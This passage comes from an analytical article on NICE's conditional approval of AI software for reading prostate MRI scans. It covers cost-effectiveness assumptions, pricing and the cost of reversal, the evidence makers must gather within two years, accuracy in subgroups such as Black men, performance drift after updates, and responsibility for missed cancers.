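| --- | --- | --- |
| QALYs gained per additional cancer found | 0.2 to 0.8 | −£47,000 to +£73,000 |
| Price per scan | £40 to £10 | −£7,000 to +£23,000 |
| Additional cancers found | 4 to 16 | +£1,000 to +£25,000 |
| Unnecessary biopsies avoided | 5 to 36 | +£6,000 to +£21,000 |
| Reading time | 1 minute longer to 4 minutes shorter | +£8,000 to +£17,000 |

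(The ranges for cancers and biopsies come from the reader study's confidence intervals. The others are invented.)

The York team planned to present its own results similarly, in a "tornado diagram" with the most influential assumption at the top. In this example, the result depends mainly on how much a man gains when AI finds a cancer that the radiologist would have missed. That gain could be small, because none of the 17 cancers that radiologists missed in PROMIS had a Gleason score of 4+3 or above, and finding them later might have done some of those men little harm.

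The York team expected a shortage of data on long-term outcomes and said it might have to make exploratory assumptions. It also warned that it might not be able to model the harm from finding and treating insignificant cancers, in which case it would only describe that harm in words. Leaving the harm out of the model would make a tool that found many grade group 1 cancers look more cost-effective than it was.

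### Prices and the cost of reversing the decision

Neither the scope nor the protocol gives a price for any of the tools. Companies may charge a one-off fee, a fee per scan, an annual subscription or a site licence. They can ask NICE to keep their prices confidential, and the York team planned to replace any confidential figures with dummy values when it shared the model.

How suppliers charge could matter as much as the price. A site licence costing £30,000 a year would add less than £6 to the cost of each scan at a hospital that reads 100 a week, but £29 at one that reads 20. Small hospitals could therefore pay the most per scan, even though NICE's committee sees particular potential for the tools there because many lack specialists. A fee per scan would avoid this.

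Hospitals may also have to pay for data storage, training, software updates and connecting the tool to PACS. NICE warns that extra software from the same company could make it harder to switch to a competitor. Pharmaphorum reported that hospitals could use the five tools "with NHS funding", but did not specify whether hospitals would receive extra money.

Because the recommendation is temporary, the York team also planned to estimate the cost of reversing it. If NICE later decides that a tool is not worth its price, hospitals will have paid for installation and training they no longer need, and may have to pay to remove the software.

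If those costs come to £40,000 per hospital and each scan otherwise produces a net benefit of £13, as in the example, a hospital would need to read about 3,000 scans to break even. That would take seven months at 100 scans a week but nearly three years at 20. Over the two-year period, a tool could therefore be good value for a large hospital and a loss for a small one, even if it worked equally well in both.

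Hospitals can limit this risk by paying per scan and refusing contracts that run beyond the evidence-generation period, but they can't undo harm to patients from a bad tool, such as a cancer missed because the software's output led a radiologist to lower a score.

### What the makers have to show

Over the two years, the makers must produce evidence on real-world accuracy, biopsy numbers, waits for biopsy and diagnosis, radiologists' capacity and workflow, and patient outcomes, according to pharmaphorum.

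The data collection will probably work like the one NICE planned for AI tools that look for polyps during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. NICE made the companies responsible for ensuring that the data are collected and analysed. It suggested an approach rather than setting a detailed study protocol, and preferred well-run randomised trials for comparing the effects of treatments. The makers of prostate MRI tools will depend on hospitals for nearly all the information they need.

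The table suggests studies that could answer each question.

| Evidence needed | Suitable study | Data that hospitals would supply | Are two years enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Compare radiologists' scores before and after they see the AI output | Both scores, biopsy results and later diagnoses | Mostly, but some missed cancers will take longer to appear |
| Biopsy numbers | Introduce the tool at different hospitals on randomly chosen dates | Biopsies and cancers found per 100 scans | Yes |
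| Waits for biopsy and diagnosis | The same staggered introduction | Dates of referral, scan, report, biopsy and result | Yes |
| Capacity and workflow | Time readings with and without AI on randomly chosen days | Reading times, overtime, outsourcing and time spent checking the software | Yes |
| Patient outcomes | Follow men in a randomised trial for many years | Complications, quality of life, progression and deaths | Only for complications and quality of life |

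Testing whether AI improves radiologists' accuracy would take relatively few patients. Suppose that for every 1,000 significant cancers, AI leads radiologists to catch 35 they would have missed and miss 10 they would have caught. Sensitivity would rise by 2.5 percentage points, as in the international reader study. Researchers would need about 560 men with significant cancer for an 80% chance of detecting that gain. If 40% of the men scanned had significant cancer, the study would need 1,400 men in total. A hospital reading 100 scans a week would reach that number in 14 weeks.

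That design tests AI only as a second reader. To test showing radiologists the AI output from the start, researchers would have to randomly assign scans to be read with or without it. They would need about 5,300 men to detect the same gain, which would take one hospital a year. Either study is feasible within two years, but each of the five tools needs a separate study.

Waits are easy to measure, but it is hard to tell what caused them to change. If a hospital introduced AI in the same month as a patient navigator like the one in East Sussex, a before-and-after comparison would include the navigator's effect in the estimate for AI. Staggering the start dates helps because hospitals that don't yet have the tool show what would have happened without it.

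The two-year data collection is too short to show whether the tools help men live longer. Almost everyone diagnosed with prostate cancer at the earliest stage lives for at least five years, and if men join a study evenly over two years, researchers will have followed them for only one year on average. NICE could use the grade of cancer at diagnosis instead of survival, but it would still need a model to estimate the effect of earlier diagnosis on survival. The most influential assumption in the example will therefore remain largely untested when NICE reassesses the tools.

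Companies will also have less than two years to collect data. In the colonoscopy plan, NICE said it would check within six months that companies had agreements to generate the evidence, then check their progress every year. If a company took six months to sign up hospitals and three to analyse the results, it would have 15 months to collect data. NICE gave the colonoscopy tools four years, according to its *New AI tools could help save lives by spotting warning signs*.

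Lucida Medical has a head start in collecting data because the NHS plans to use Prostate Intelligence on 10,000 scans in its pilot. If 40% of the men scanned have significant cancer, the pilot will include about 4,000 cancers. That is more than enough to measure accuracy if the hospitals save radiologists' unaided scores and link them to biopsy results. DeepHealth Prostate and ProstatID were not in NHS use in March, so their makers may have to find their first NHS hospitals before they can collect data.

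### Why NICE left out hProstate and mdprostate

NICE's March documents predate the committee's decision and do not explain it, though they rule out some simple explanations. Neither hProstate nor mdprostate was in NHS use, but nor were two tools that the committee backed. hProstate and mdprostate both had CE marks, so the committee probably did not exclude them for lack of regulatory approval.

Gaps in NICE's information about hProstate may explain why it was excluded, but they do not explain the decision on mdprostate. NICE had recorded that radiologists would use mdprostate for people aged 35 to 99 with suspected cancer, that it ran on a local server, and that it was unsuitable for prostates smaller than 5 ml. The committee may have found too little evidence that mdprostate worked.

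Most of the tools had little published evidence. In a draft search of MEDLINE, a large database of medical research, the York team found only seven records that mentioned any of seven product names, including hProstate and mdprostate. The search could have missed studies that described a product without naming it. Companies could also submit unpublished data, so the committee's decision may have depended partly on how much each company sent.

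In the colonoscopy assessment, NICE let hospitals use the tools it did not back, but only in research. If the same rule applies here, the makers of hProstate and mdprostate could still produce the missing evidence, but without income from routine NHS use.

### Groups hidden by the average

A tool can perform much worse in a small group of men without much effect on its overall results. Suppose 1,000 men have significant cancer, and a tool detects 92% of the cancers in 900 of them but only 70% in the other 100. Its overall sensitivity is still about 90%, but men in the smaller group are nearly four times as likely to have their cancer missed.

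In the Siemens study that Hall covered, a fifth of the patients were men under active surveillance, and the AUC for them was much lower than the overall AUC.

Black men are the group of most concern because they have a higher risk of prostate cancer and tend to develop it younger. Developers may also have had too few of their scans to train or test the software properly. In its *Equality and health inequality impact assessment* (2026), NICE told the committee to consider whether results would apply to ethnic groups with few scans in the training data.

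An ordinary accuracy study would be too small to settle this. In the 2021 census, 4% of people in England and Wales were Black. A study of 1,400 men with the same proportion would include 56 Black men, of whom about 22 would have significant cancer if the rate were 40%. If radiologists using AI found 20 of those cancers, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from about 72% to 97%. Researchers would need to recruit far more Black men, for example by choosing hospitals that serve large Black communities, or combine results from many hospitals.

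Under its methods manual, NICE looks for groups in which a technology might work differently, especially where this raises an equality issue. However, the York protocol names only men who have bpMRI and men who have mpMRI as subgroups. The York team also warned that it might not be able to model differences between the populations used to train the algorithms. The two-year data collection is therefore the main chance to find out whether the tools work equally well for Black men.

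NICE is also concerned about people aged 40 or below. Few of them have prostate cancer, so even a large study might include only a handful of cases. Hospitals could pool these cases nationally, but for now they should treat the tools' accuracy in this group as unknown.

Many problems with metal implants will be obvious before anyone relies on the AI's result. Some pacemakers and cochlear implants rule out MRI, so AI can't help those patients. Most modern joint replacements are safe in a scanner, though a metal hip can distort the images. Experts also told NICE that the tools may work less well after pelvic treatment, or in people with unusual anatomy, inflammation of the prostate or significant benign enlargement.

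Studies often leave out patients whose scans the software cannot analyse, which makes a tool look more accurate and more widely usable than it is. If a tool had 92% sensitivity on usable scans but could not analyse one man in ten, it would flag only 83% of all significant cancers, assuming the excluded men were just as likely to have cancer. Hospitals should report how many scans the software rejected as well as its accuracy on the rest.

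Hospitals without specialists have the most to gain from these tools but may also see the worst results. NICE notes that some rural and underserved areas lack specialist uroradiologists or have limited access to MRI, and that smaller centres may offer only bpMRI. It asked its committee to consider how costs and benefits might differ where image quality is poor. If mainly teaching hospitals volunteer to collect data, NICE will learn little about the hospitals its committee expects the tools to help most.

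### Updates, drift and responsibility for errors

A tool's accuracy can change after a hospital installs it, which is known as performance drift. The maker may update the software, or the hospital may replace a scanner or change its settings so that new scans no longer resemble the training images. The hospital's patients may also change.

Before installing an update, a hospital can run the old and new versions on the same stored scans with known biopsy results. Any difference in the results must then come from the software. This test will not reveal problems caused by a new scanner, so the hospital also needs to monitor the software's results on new patients. The Royal College of Radiologists has published guidance on monitoring AI after installation.

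One simple check is the share of scans that the software flags. In the earlier example, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity flagged 60 of the hospital's 100 weekly scans. If sensitivity fell to 80%, it would flag 56. That change would be hard to notice at first, because random variation makes anything from 50 to 70 flags normal in a single week. Over ten weeks, the normal range narrows to about 57% to 63%, and a rate of 56% would start to look unusual. By then the software would have missed about 40 more cancers than usual, though radiologists might have caught many of them.

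The flag rate can also stay the same while accuracy worsens, if the software misses more cancers and raises more false alarms. So hospitals also need to compare AI results with biopsy results, even though biopsy results arrive later and reveal few cancers in men with clear scans.

Software updates also complicate the evidence collection. If a maker replaces its detection algorithm after a year, the first year's results may not apply to the product on sale when NICE reassesses it. Recording the software version with every result and retesting after each major change seems more practical than having hospitals refuse updates for two years, since patients might then miss out on a better version. Under the colonoscopy plan, companies had to tell NICE about significant software changes.

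Drift could make it hard to decide who is responsible for a missed cancer. An NHS hospital is normally liable for a radiologist's negligence, while a maker may be liable for a defective product. But if a scanner upgrade made the software less accurate, the radiologist might not have been able to tell, and the maker could argue that the hospital should have noticed. A contract should state who tests the tool after such changes and who must report a problem.

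The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, published its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* in September 2026. In the foreword, the commission's chairs reported that people want accountability to remain clear when hospitals use AI. One chapter covers regulation throughout a product's life, which is relevant to drift. The recommendations are for a future regulatory framework, so hospitals can't rely on them to settle who is responsible under contracts they sign now.

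### If hospitals collect too little data

Prabhakar Rajan, the urologist who commented on the draft for the Science Media Centre, wants researchers to establish whether the tools reduce unnecessary biopsies and overdiagnosis, work equally well for different patient groups, and bring patients meaningful benefits. Good detection alone would not prove any of these.

Rajan declared that he is a director and founder of healthXY Ltd and has received consultancy, advisory or speaker payments from Antev, Medtronic and Janssen-Cilag. He has also received educational support from Medtronic, Janssen-Cilag, Angiodynamics, EDAP TMS and HC 21 Healthcare. None of these companies makes any of the five tools.

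The usual reply to Rajan's caution is that researchers can't measure the effects of routine use until hospitals use the tools. Rajan seems to accept this, and described the limited evidence as NICE's reason for combining conditional use with further data collection. The argument is reasonable, but a hospital could analyse 10,000 scans with AI and still learn almost nothing about accuracy if it didn't save the radiologists' unaided scores or link the readings to biopsy results.

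Manufacturers need good evidence to win a recommendation for routine use, but they can sell their products during the two-year data collection even if the data are poor. Hospitals do much of the work of collecting the data and may get little in return. Hospitals with too few radiologists and poor IT will find this work hardest, so the most data would probably be missing from the places NICE most needs to know about.

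If the evidence is still thin after two years, NICE could extend the period, restrict the tools to research or recommend them for routine use anyway. Extending the period would help only if hospitals started collecting better data. Restricting the tools to research would disrupt hospitals that had come to depend on them. Recommending routine use could be tempting because hospitals would already have paid for installation and training, so keeping a tool would look cheaper than adopting it had been.

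Waiting also makes a fair comparison harder. Once most hospitals use AI, few will be left for comparing waits and biopsy numbers without it. NICE could reduce that risk by staggering the start dates and making data collection a condition of using the tools. For each scan, hospitals would need to save the AI result and software version, the radiologist's final score, the dates of each step and any biopsy result. They would also need a radiologist's score made without AI, at least for a random sample of scans. Much of this information already passes through hospital systems, but the scores made without AI are easy to lose, and hospitals can't recover them later.
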